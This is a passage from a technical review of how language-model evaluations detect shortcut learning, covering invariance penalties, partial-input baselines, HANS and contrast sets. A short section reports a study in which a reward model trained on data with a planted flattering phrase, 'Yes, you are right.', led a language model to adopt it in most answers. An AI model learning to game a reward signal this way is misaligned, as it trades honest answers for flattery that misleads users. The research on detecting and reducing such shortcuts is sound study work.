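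Under these assumptions, the invariant model with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution also has the lowest expected loss of any invariant model on the new one. In the anti-causal case, the argument takes a few lines. Write X* for the part of the text that Z does not influence. The best invariant prediction depends on

P(Y | X*) = P(X* | Y) P(Y) / P(X*).

The label alone determines the distribution of X*, so changing the confounder or the selection rule does not change P(X* | Y). P(Y) is fixed by assumption, so P(X*), which follows from these two, is also unchanged. The best prediction is therefore the same in both distributions, and so is the expected accuracy of any invariant model.

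The guarantee depends on the assumption about label frequencies. The classifier that flags 95% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones is right 85% of the time when half the patients are ill. At a hospital where 20% are ill, it is right 79% of the time, although it still flags the same share of each group. The theorem also gives no guarantee if doctors at a new hospital describe the condition in different terms, because that changes P(X* | Y).

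When the text causes the label, the theorem needs more assumptions. The association must be purely spurious, and selection and confounding cannot both be present. If there is confounding, the confounder's effect on the label must also add to the text's effect without altering it. This last assumption would fail if book buyers preferred long reviews and clothes buyers short ones. The relation between text and votes would then depend on the mix of products, and what a model learned from one mix might not hold for another.

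### Why the invariant model may not be the best one

The theorem compares invariant models only with each other, so a model that isn't invariant may do better on every distribution the theorem covers. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant model does not always have the best worst-case performance.

In their counterexample, a text consists of a single feature, which is present only when Y and Z both equal 1. An example would be a phrase like "I laughed until I cried" that occurs in every favourable review of a comedy and nowhere else. Changing the genre would remove the phrase, so an invariant model has to ignore it and make the same prediction for every review. If half the reviews are favourable, that model is right half the time. A rule that predicts "favourable" when the phrase occurs and "unfavourable" otherwise is right for all unfavourable reviews and for favourable reviews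 of comedies. Its accuracy is 75% if genre and rating are unrelated, and never falls below 50%, however strongly they are associated.

The phrase belongs to the part of the text that depends on both the rating (Y) and the genre (Z). If that part adds no information about the rating, and every genre in the data occurs with more than one rating, the best invariant model also has the best worst-case performance. Under these conditions, any model that performs better by using the association between genre and rating will perform worse when that association reverses.

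Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, apply a similar result to clinical notes by caregivers with different writing styles. They assume that the diagnosis affects the text and that a classifier can recover everything relevant from the note without using the caregiver's style. Under these assumptions, the best classifier for data in which caregiver and diagnosis are unrelated also has the best worst-case accuracy. To approximate such data, they had a language model rewrite each note in the style of other caregivers. The model might invent facts, such as blood pressure readings, because one caregiver always includes them, so the method also uses other information about the patient. Training on the rewritten notes gave higher accuracy outside the training distribution than standard methods for learning invariant models.

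### Experiments on Amazon reviews and MultiNLI

Veitch and colleagues first tested the penalties on BERT using Amazon clothing reviews, with an artificial property added so that exact counterfactuals were available. They attached one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the", producing "thexxxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyyy" in others. They sampled the reviews so that the ending agreed with the star rating, coded as high or low, in 30% of cases. This task is anti-causal, so the conditional penalty matches it. When they swapped the endings, the best model with the conditional penalty changed its predicted label on 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% for the best model with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty also made predictions stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

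In a second experiment, the star score served as a stand-in for sentiment. Models predicted either whether a review had received many helpfulness votes, which is a causal task, or whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which is anti-causal because the product shapes the review. Veitch and colleagues perturbed the reviews by replacing positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to these swaps in both tasks, but the marginal penalty made them more sensitive on the clothing task.

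The researchers then varied how often sentiment agreed with the label. The two agreed in 30% of training reviews, and models trained without a penalty became much less accurate as agreement rose above that level. At 80% agreement, the unpenalised model for helpfulness did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty did better on the new distributions but were somewhat less accurate on the original one, where the shortcut still worked. Veitch and colleagues created these shifts by resampling reviews or moving the threshold for "many votes", and they kept the labels balanced. The experiment therefore supports the theory for shifts designed to meet most of its assumptions, but it is weaker evidence about shifts that arise naturally.

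In the MultiNLI experiment, Z was the presence of a negation word, and items were grouped by label and negation. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy and slightly reduced accuracy overall, while the marginal penalty did not improve on the unpenalised model. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave every item the same label, so its predictions were perfectly invariant but its accuracy on some groups was 0%.

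This result is weaker evidence for invariance than the Amazon tests because the experiment did not edit any items to see whether answers changed. A gain for the worst group is also close to what the penalty directly enforces, since accuracy within each label is the same with and without a negation word if predictions are independent of negation given the label. Invariance to negation is a doubtful goal, too, if "not" is a necessary feature, as Joshi and colleagues argue. When they removed features from a model's internal representations, removing lexical overlap, which is also necessary in their sense, greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest group, but removing the planted exclamation marks had little effect.

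### Limits of the theory

The main limitation Veitch and colleagues name is that the part of the text unaffected by Z must also be statistically unrelated to Z, except through the non-causal link between Z and the label. A common cause can violate this condition. If certain reviewers both prefer horror films and write more clearly, clarity will correlate with genre even though genre doesn't affect it. The penalty then discards useful information. Veitch and colleagues also found it unclear how to apply their approach to tasks with more complicated outputs, such as question answering. Feder and colleagues add in their survey that the property of interest is often unrecorded. For example, someone who wants a model to ignore dialect may know only where the writers live.

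Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that Z does not influence. If Z influences every variable, the only invariant functions are constant. Genre may well have some influence on every word of a film review, in which case an exactly invariant model would have nothing to use. The result does not rule out a model whose answers rarely change, but Veitch and colleagues' theorem gives no error bound for models that are only approximately invariant.

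### Perturbation tests on large language models

An edit always changes some wording along with the property of interest. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 a set of 919 medical questions, then swapped the patient's gender in each. The answer changed in 14.9% of cases after the swap and in 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence instead, a difference well within chance. The swap therefore gives no good evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender, although changing one answer in seven after a harmless paraphrase does make it unreliable. They also revisited a study that had found medical models to be sensitive to gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect significantly larger than the paraphrase baseline. The same method did detect gender bias in classifying people's occupations from short biographies.

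A model can also pass a perturbation test even when the perturbation affects it. If the probability it gives to "yes" drops from 95% to 85%, its answer stays the same, so Yang and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities as well as answers.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied Veitch and colleagues' penalties to reward models. A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and developers then train a language model to earn high scores. In one experiment, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the start of the rejected answer otherwise. After ordinary training, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty, which compares preferred and rejected answers separately,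 reduced it to 19.78%. But when the researchers used a single method to build biased sets of shoe reviews and film reviews, the conditional penalty gave higher accuracy than the marginal penalty only on the shoe reviews. On the film reviews, it gave lower accuracy than the marginal penalty and than no penalty. Knowing how the data arose was evidently not enough to predict which penalty would preserve accuracy.

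Open-ended answers need a different definition of invariance, because two answers can differ in wording and give the same advice. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) require that a model's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone have roughly the same distribution under both versions of a prompt. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They then trained a small language model with a reward model, using the pairs where the difference should not affect the answer. Ordinary training made the answers more helpful but increased the differences between groups. Four methods for limiting these differences slowed this increase but did not prevent it. A model that passes an invariance test may therefore fail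 it after further training.

One of the four methods trained the model to give each next word the same probability under both versions of the prompt. The model did well on tests with fixed answer options but much worse on open-ended questions, where its two answers began alike and then diverged.

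## Tests that remove part of the input

Any edit to a text can change more than the evaluator intended. Deleting part of the input is simpler, because nobody has to write a new version. If a task is meant to need two pieces of information and a model still scores well with only one, some items must be solvable another way. NLI is meant to need both a premise and a hypothesis, so a model given only the hypothesis should do no better than the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

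Some researchers delete the premise from both the training and test data, then train a new model on what is left. That model's score, called a partial-input baseline, describes the dataset. Other researchers delete words only from the test items given to an already trained model, so the result also depends on how that model handles text with missing words.

### Hypothesis-only baselines

Two teams published partial-input baselines for NLI in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis. It correctly labelled 67% of SNLI, against a majority baseline of 34.3%, and 53.9% of MultiNLI, against 35.4%. Negation was one cue, but there were others. The workers who wrote the hypotheses often produced entailments by making a detail more general, so "animal" and "outdoors" came to signal entailment. Many of the photos described in the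 premises showed dogs, and "cat" became a sign of contradiction. Length was also a cue, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, in which the sample entailment for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors."

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. The network beat the majority baseline on six.

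| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates, such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing" | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | A program generated them from premises | 62.6% | 57.3% |
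| FN+ | Premises with a word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% |

On the other four datasets, the network gave every item the most common label. The gains were largest where workers wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label, but the SPR result shows that cues can also arise when hypotheses aren't written this way. The network scored 86.6% on SPR, above the best published score of 80.6%.

A model can also succeed without the premise by using world knowledge. For example, it could accept the SciTail hypothesis that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes if it had learned that fact in training. Poliak and colleagues allow that using such knowledge may be part of understanding language, though it is not what NLI is meant to test.

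Using language models to write the items does not remove the cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on hypotheses from three language models also reached high accuracy without the premise. These classifiers did much better on text from other language models than on SNLI, so text from different models may share cues that are less common in SNLI.

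### MultiNLI and ANLI without nouns

In earlier experiments, researchers deleted every noun from MultiNLI's test items. People found many of the resulting texts difficult or impossible to label, yet RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 72.8%. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) repeated this work with eight large language models. They compared MultiNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models, which left less room for simple cues.

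In the bamboo seller example from the first section, the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Deleting its nouns gives "A is not taking for any of her", which still contains "not". Keeping only its nouns and verbs gives "woman is taking money sticks", which loses "not" along with function words such as "for" and "any".

Models start from different scores, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

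R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c).

Here s_clean is the score on intact items, s_pert is the score after the deletion, and c is the score from guessing. R is 100 if the deletion does not change the score and 0 if the score falls to chance. With three labels, chance is 33.3%. If a model scores 89.3% on intact items, R = 70 means it scores 33.3 + 0.70 × 56.0, or about 72.5%, without nouns.

| System | R on MultiNLI without nouns | R on ANLI without nouns |
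|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 38 |

The systems that answered directly all kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. Of the two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, the larger kept about as much as the smaller on MultiNLI and only slightly more on ANLI.

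Only Grok 4.7 had nearly the same R on both datasets. It was also the only model that reasoned before answering, but one model isn't enough to establish that reasoning caused the difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on just 400 items per task.

Damaged text also pushes models towards a single answer, which makes raw accuracy misleading. When nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of MultiNLI items, up from 63% on intact ones. Its raw accuracy fell from 67.2% to 35.3%, which would make R only about 6. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each answer's average score across all items from its score on each item, then took the highest result as the prediction. If "neutral" scores highly on every damaged item, for example, the corrected method predicts it only where its score is unusually high. With this correction, Muse Glimmer's R was 47, so the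 model still had a good deal of information about the labels. DeepSeek's R rose from 22 to 49. Mistral and Grok did not provide answer scores, so their figures come from raw accuracy and may be too low.

### Memorisation or shortcuts

A model could do well on MultiNLI items with parts deleted because its training data included the originals and it can match the remaining text to them. This is plausible, since MultiNLI is old and widely copied. If memorisation explains the scores, accuracy should fall less on items that were in the training data. If shortcuts explain them, accuracy should fall less on items with strong hypothesis cues, unless the deletion removes those cues.

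Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first looked for signs of contamination. They had Qwen fill in a missing word that appeared nowhere else in the item, and it recovered words from ANLI about as often as from MultiNLI. They also used an indicator based on the probabilities a model assigns to an item's rarest words. For OLMo 3 32B, this indicator was higher on the first two rounds of ANLI than on MultiNLI, but Qwen showed no such pattern.

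They also searched a public collection of OLMo training data for exact 13-word sequences and found matches for 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of those in MultiNLI. ANLI's early rounds took their premises from Wikipedia, so OLMo had probably seen the source articles rather than the benchmark. If familiar text made models robust, ANLI should have been easier than MultiNLI to solve without nouns.

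They then compared the accuracy lost on items whose premises were found in the training data with the accuracy lost on items whose premises were not. Seven of the 80 comparisons had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, compared with about four expected by chance, and the differences went in both directions. This is fairly weak evidence against memorisation of the benchmark itself. Long hypotheses rarely appeared in the training data, and the 10 to 18 matches per task were too few to compare. The search would also miss paraphrased or reformatted copies, and it covered the data for OLMo 2, an earlier version of the models.

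A simple classifier that reads only the hypothesis scores 54.3% on MultiNLI, which is evidence that the benchmark contains shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis called the items it got right "easy" and the rest "hard". When they deleted the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones. The gap was 10.2 points when they shuffled the words and 18.1 when they removed the premise. When they kept only nouns and verbs, Qwen and the two OLMo models instead lost between 2.3 and 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones.

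Other models did not show this pattern consistently. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items when the nouns were missing, and Mistral showed no difference. The models that companies host on their own servers may have memorised MultiNLI, since nobody outside those companies knows the training data. These models may also use cues that the simple classifier missed.

To test the models on text they could not have seen, the researchers built 368 new items. Most of the premises came from Wikipedia articles and news summaries written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the experiment wrote two sets of hypotheses for them, one following MultiNLI's instructions and examples and the other following instructions to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the results without seeing the intended answers. After removing disputed and flawed items,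 the researchers kept 168 items from the first set and 148 from the second. The other 52 items pair sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article.

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items (R of 50–75) than on the cue-free items (R of 37–57). When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items (R of 62–74) than on the MultiNLI-style items (R of 42–59). Memorisation cannot explain either result, because the items were new.

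The reversal may also have happened because the test deleted negation words, which Joshi and colleagues argued are often necessary to the meaning of a hypothesis. Deleting "not" from the bamboo seller's contradiction leaves something close to "a woman is taking money", which no longer contradicts the premise. Even a model that understood the sentence would then change its answer. In the new data, 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions contained a negation word and none of the cue-free ones did, so deleting function words damaged the two sets differently. The results without nouns do not have this problem, but the sets also differed in other ways, including the length of the hypotheses. Most items had only one human label, from volunteers who were not native speakers of English.

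With the text intact, the models scored between 93% and 98% on the cue-free items, so they could draw this kind of inference without the cues, however they reached their answers on MultiNLI.

A model can also answer correctly without part of the input because it learned the answer in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies evidence passages with each question. They damaged the passages and left the questions intact. Models tended to answer "yes" when the evidence was poor, so the researchers measured AUC, the probability that a question whose answer is "yes" gets a higher score for "yes" than one whose answer is "no". Without evidence, five models kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUC, compared with 26–51% on MultiNLI without the premise.

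A classifier that read only the BioASQ questions scored 64.5% on the newer test sets, just below the majority baseline of 64.9%, so simple cues in the wording do not explain the high scores after deletion. Keeping only the nouns and verbs in the evidence also barely lowered scores. Most likely, the models already knew the biomedical facts. High scores after deletion therefore have different causes on BioASQ and MultiNLI, even though R may be similar.

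### Multiple-choice items without the question

On a multiple-choice benchmark, the equivalent test removes the question and leaves the answer options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models a few sample items and then asked them to choose from the options alone. The benchmarks were ARC (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues). The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style could have given the answer away.

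To check for memorisation, Balepur and colleagues showed models the question with the correct answer repeated four times and asked for its original letter. Only a model that had memorised the letter could do better than guess. They also left the options blank or omitted them. Across these tests, a model scored above the baseline only once, and only slightly. This makes exact memorisation unlikely, but a model that remembered the wording of an answer and not its letter would also fail these tests.

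The researchers then asked the models to infer the missing question from the options and answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing an option directly. They examined 50 ARC items that LLaMA-2 answered correctly this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the inferred question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. When the final answer was wrong, none of the inferred questions matched the original.

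Later models write out their reasoning, which gives some indication of how they choose answers. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve of these models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. All twelve scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where chance is about 25%. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy without the question in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and it helped in at least 25 when the question was included.

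One of the researchers sorted 180 reasoning traces on ARC by strategy, and a second checked a sample. In some traces, the models relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for patterns, or tried to infer the missing question. When a model inferred a question, it matched the original in 83% of cases where the model chose correctly and 9% where it chose wrongly. Shallow cues were more common in traces that led to wrong answers.

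A written trace may not show what produced an answer. To test this, Balepur and colleagues planted oddities in 42 items, such as a duplicate of the correct option. The models always either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer. In more than 90% of cases, GPT-5 could also tell from the trace which option the model had picked. The researchers still treat the traces only as soft evidence.

In one case, the researchers changed an item to test the explanation in a model's trace. The question asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because, according to its trace, it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose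 the bottle.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models for memorization by having them reconstruct medical exam questions from the answer options. The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four, but they remained accurate on the rest, so their scores did not depend mainly on questions they could reproduce this way. The researchers acknowledge that a model may infer a question from distinctive options without remembering it, and that failing to reconstruct a question does not prove the model never saw it.

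Nananukul and Kejriwal also kept the questions and removed the options, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Options help a model recognise an answer it could not produce, but they also specify what kind of answer the examiner wants. Some of the fall may come from questions that have several reasonable answers without the options.

### When a partial-input model fails

Researchers sometimes take a low partial-input score as proof that a dataset has no shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a counterexample by adding a code word to each premise and hypothesis in SNLI. The pair of code words gives away the label:

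| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so it doesn't predict the label on its own. A model that sees both sentences can memorise the nine combinations and score 100% without understanding English. Neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only baseline can detect the code.

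SNLI itself contains a weaker version of this problem. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on only the hypotheses, and it scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of each premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the first classifier's errors. One of these items paired "The young boy is crying" with the noun "camera". The noun doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but people in photo captions often smile at the camera, and the classifier had seen similar pairs in training.

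A baseline may also fail because the model is too weak. Poliak and colleagues' network did no better than the majority baseline on some datasets, including DPR. The hypotheses in DPR are complete sentences such as "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". The premise is the same sentence with "they" in place of the second "dogs". The hypothesis therefore contains nearly everything a person would need to judge it, but the network could not use that information.

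Training a model to answer without the questions can expose cues that prompting alone does not. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in this way. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, compared with 23% when only prompted and 10% by chance. They also tested GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers had selected to reduce such cues. Models prompted without the question did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but after training, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

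Removing the items that a baseline solves can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of deleting every contradiction that contains "no". The word would then appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model could learn to use it to rule out contradiction.

### Available cues and used cues

A high partial-input score shows that a cue is available, meaning that some model could use it to predict the answer, but it doesn't show that a particular model uses the cue. In the hypothetical benchmark from the first section, where the word "not" agreed with the label on 90% of items, a classifier trained only on hypotheses would score about 90%. It would get this score whether the model under evaluation was the one that relies on the cue or the one that compares the two sentences.

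Gururangan and colleagues tried to measure how much three NLI models use cues in the hypothesis by testing them on the items their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on the SNLI items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But a model that made the same predictions as the classifier would have scored 0% on the rest, so the best model must have used other information. Items without helpful cues may also be harder for other reasons.

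Comparing groups of items can suggest opposite conclusions for multiple-choice tests too. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that models were much more accurate on items they could also answer from the options alone than on others, but slightly less accurate on items where its audit identified a shortcut. The items a model can answer without the question may just be on subjects it has learned well.

A sensitivity test is more direct. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) selected SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, which was set in a green field. The new premise put the girl on an ox in the middle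 of the Sahara, so the hypothesis followed from it.

Given both sentences, RoBERTa scored 91% on the ordinary test set and about 73% on the 300 edited SNLI items. The word-counting model, also given both, scored 16% on the edited items. RoBERTa was therefore using the premise, even though its training data was full of cues. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes but only 42% when a neutral item became an entailment, so cues in the hypothesis may still have misled it in those cases. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but not proof that it is.

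*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies an invariance test to language models that read a record of an AI agent's actions and try to find the error. The test moves a cue within the record without moving the error.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, asked whether cues in the answer options affect model rankings. They searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions that could share the same two options but had different correct answers. For example, both questions might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with "the sun" correct for one and "the rain" for the other. A model that ignores the question can do no better than chance on such pairs. The search produced 820 questions, and three annotators found the wrong options more plausible than those in randomly matched pairs.

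Twelve language models ranked in nearly the same order on these questions as on the original datasets. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 with five sample items in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. This suggests that the best models did not rank highest because they relied more on cues in the options. But if all twelve relied on the cues to a similar degree, the cues could have inflated their scores without changing the ranking.

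## Tests that edit an example to change or keep its label

Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises to test whether a model's answer changes with the correct label. Other researchers have built whole test sets around such changes, some from sentence templates and some by editing natural text.

### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether NLI models judge entailment by word overlap. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Swapping the two nouns in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which still contains all the hypothesis's words but no longer entails it. A model that only checks for shared words answers "entailment" both times.

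HANS targets three rules of this type, each a special case of the one above it in the table.

| Heuristic | A premise entails any... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
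| Constituent | complete unit of its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

These rules usually give the right answer on MultiNLI. In its training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 items that support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting items, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label these correctly with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

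For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five templates where it works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 items from each. They chose nouns and verbs that remain plausible when swapped, because anyone could reject a sentence like "The book read the student" without the premise. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the MultiNLI training set. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a failed inference was neutral or a contradiction.

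A BERT model trained on MultiNLI scored 84% on its test set. On HANS, the model got at least 95% of the entailments right for every heuristic. On the non-entailments, where guessing would give 50%, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. Three older models scored between 1% and 11% on the non-entailments.

Joshi and colleagues' objection, that HANS also requires understanding constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, explains only part of BERT's errors. BERT scored 0% on items that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", which contain no unusual grammar. Crowd workers found HANS hard, with 76% accuracy compared with 97% for three linguists, but they did about equally well on entailments and non-entailments, whereas almost all of BERT's errors were wrong answers of "entailment". BERT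 did not always follow the heuristics, and it correctly rejected about half of the items in which a word like "if" or "unless" introduced the clause. After training on MultiNLI plus new items built from the same templates, it scored 100%, so it could learn the distinctions.

Later models show a weaker form of the same pattern. Madaan and colleagues found that six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did badly on HANS with no sample items in the prompt but much better with even one. The larger models generally did best. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a prompted Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.6% on HANS, the average of 98.9% on entailments and 42.3% on non-entailments. Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), which is hardly better than answering "entailment" every time. Both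 models are small by 2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

### Contrast sets

HANS isolates its heuristics well, but its sentences are all about actors, judges and similar characters, and follow just 30 patterns. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts from existing test items instead. Researchers who knew a dataset well, often its creators, made small edits that usually changed the correct answer. For example, in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" describes "talks". If the phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it describes "demanded", and a program that analyses grammar should attach it to that word instead.

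Formally, a contrast set C(x) is a sample of items x′, with their correct labels y′, that lie within some distance ε of an original item x:

C(x) ⊂ {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}.

Nobody has a satisfactory formula for the distance d between two texts, so the editors judged for themselves how close each edit was to the original. They did not check their edits against a model's answers, because that would have tailored the test to one model's weaknesses. A model's consistency is the share of sets in which it answers the original and every edited version correctly.

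Consistency can be much lower than accuracy. Suppose a test has 100 sets, each with one original and four edits, and a model answers 450 of the 500 items correctly. Its accuracy is 90%. If the 50 errors fall in 50 different sets, its consistency is only 50%. If errors occur independently, it is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. If all the errors are in ten sets, it is 90%. With m items per set and an accuracy of a, consistency can range from max(0, 1 − m(1 − a)) to a. A low score therefore results partly from requiring every item in a set to be correct, and scores from sets of different sizes are not comparable.

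Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Attachment of phrases | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
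| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Reading with pronouns and other references | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a text to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The metrics differ between rows, and most of the models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa or similar systems, which are now of historical interest.

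In the IMDb row, each set has one original review and one edit that reverses its sentiment. The model got about 6% of originals and 16% of edits wrong. These add up to roughly the 22% of sets it failed, so it almost never got both versions wrong. Because there are only two labels, whenever the model got exactly one version right, it had given both the same label. It therefore missed the change of sentiment in about a fifth of the pairs. The parser tested on UD English had a similar problem. It usually had two plausible words to choose between, and its consistency was 17.3%, so it rarely changed its choice when the phrase changed.

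Edited items might be harder than the originals. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original and 100 edited items from each of four datasets, with nobody answering items they had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. The models' scores fell by more on all four, but on Quoref greater difficulty may explain much of the model's 15-point drop. On ROPES, the researchers scored 76.0% on originals and 73.0% on edits. With one edit per set, their consistency could not have been above 73%, so 73% is a fairer reference point than 100% for the model's consistency of 17.6%.

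A contrast set can show that a model gets some nearby cases wrong, but not that it gets them all right, because the editors make only a few of the possible edits. Gardner and colleagues accept this limit and point out that ordinary test sets have it too.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) takes a different approach, based on software testing. It introduces CheckList, a grid whose rows are language abilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are types of test. These include invariance tests, where an edit should leave the output unchanged, and directional tests, where an edit should move the output in a known direction or at least not in the opposite one. Neither type requires a label for the original text, so evaluators can use any text they have.

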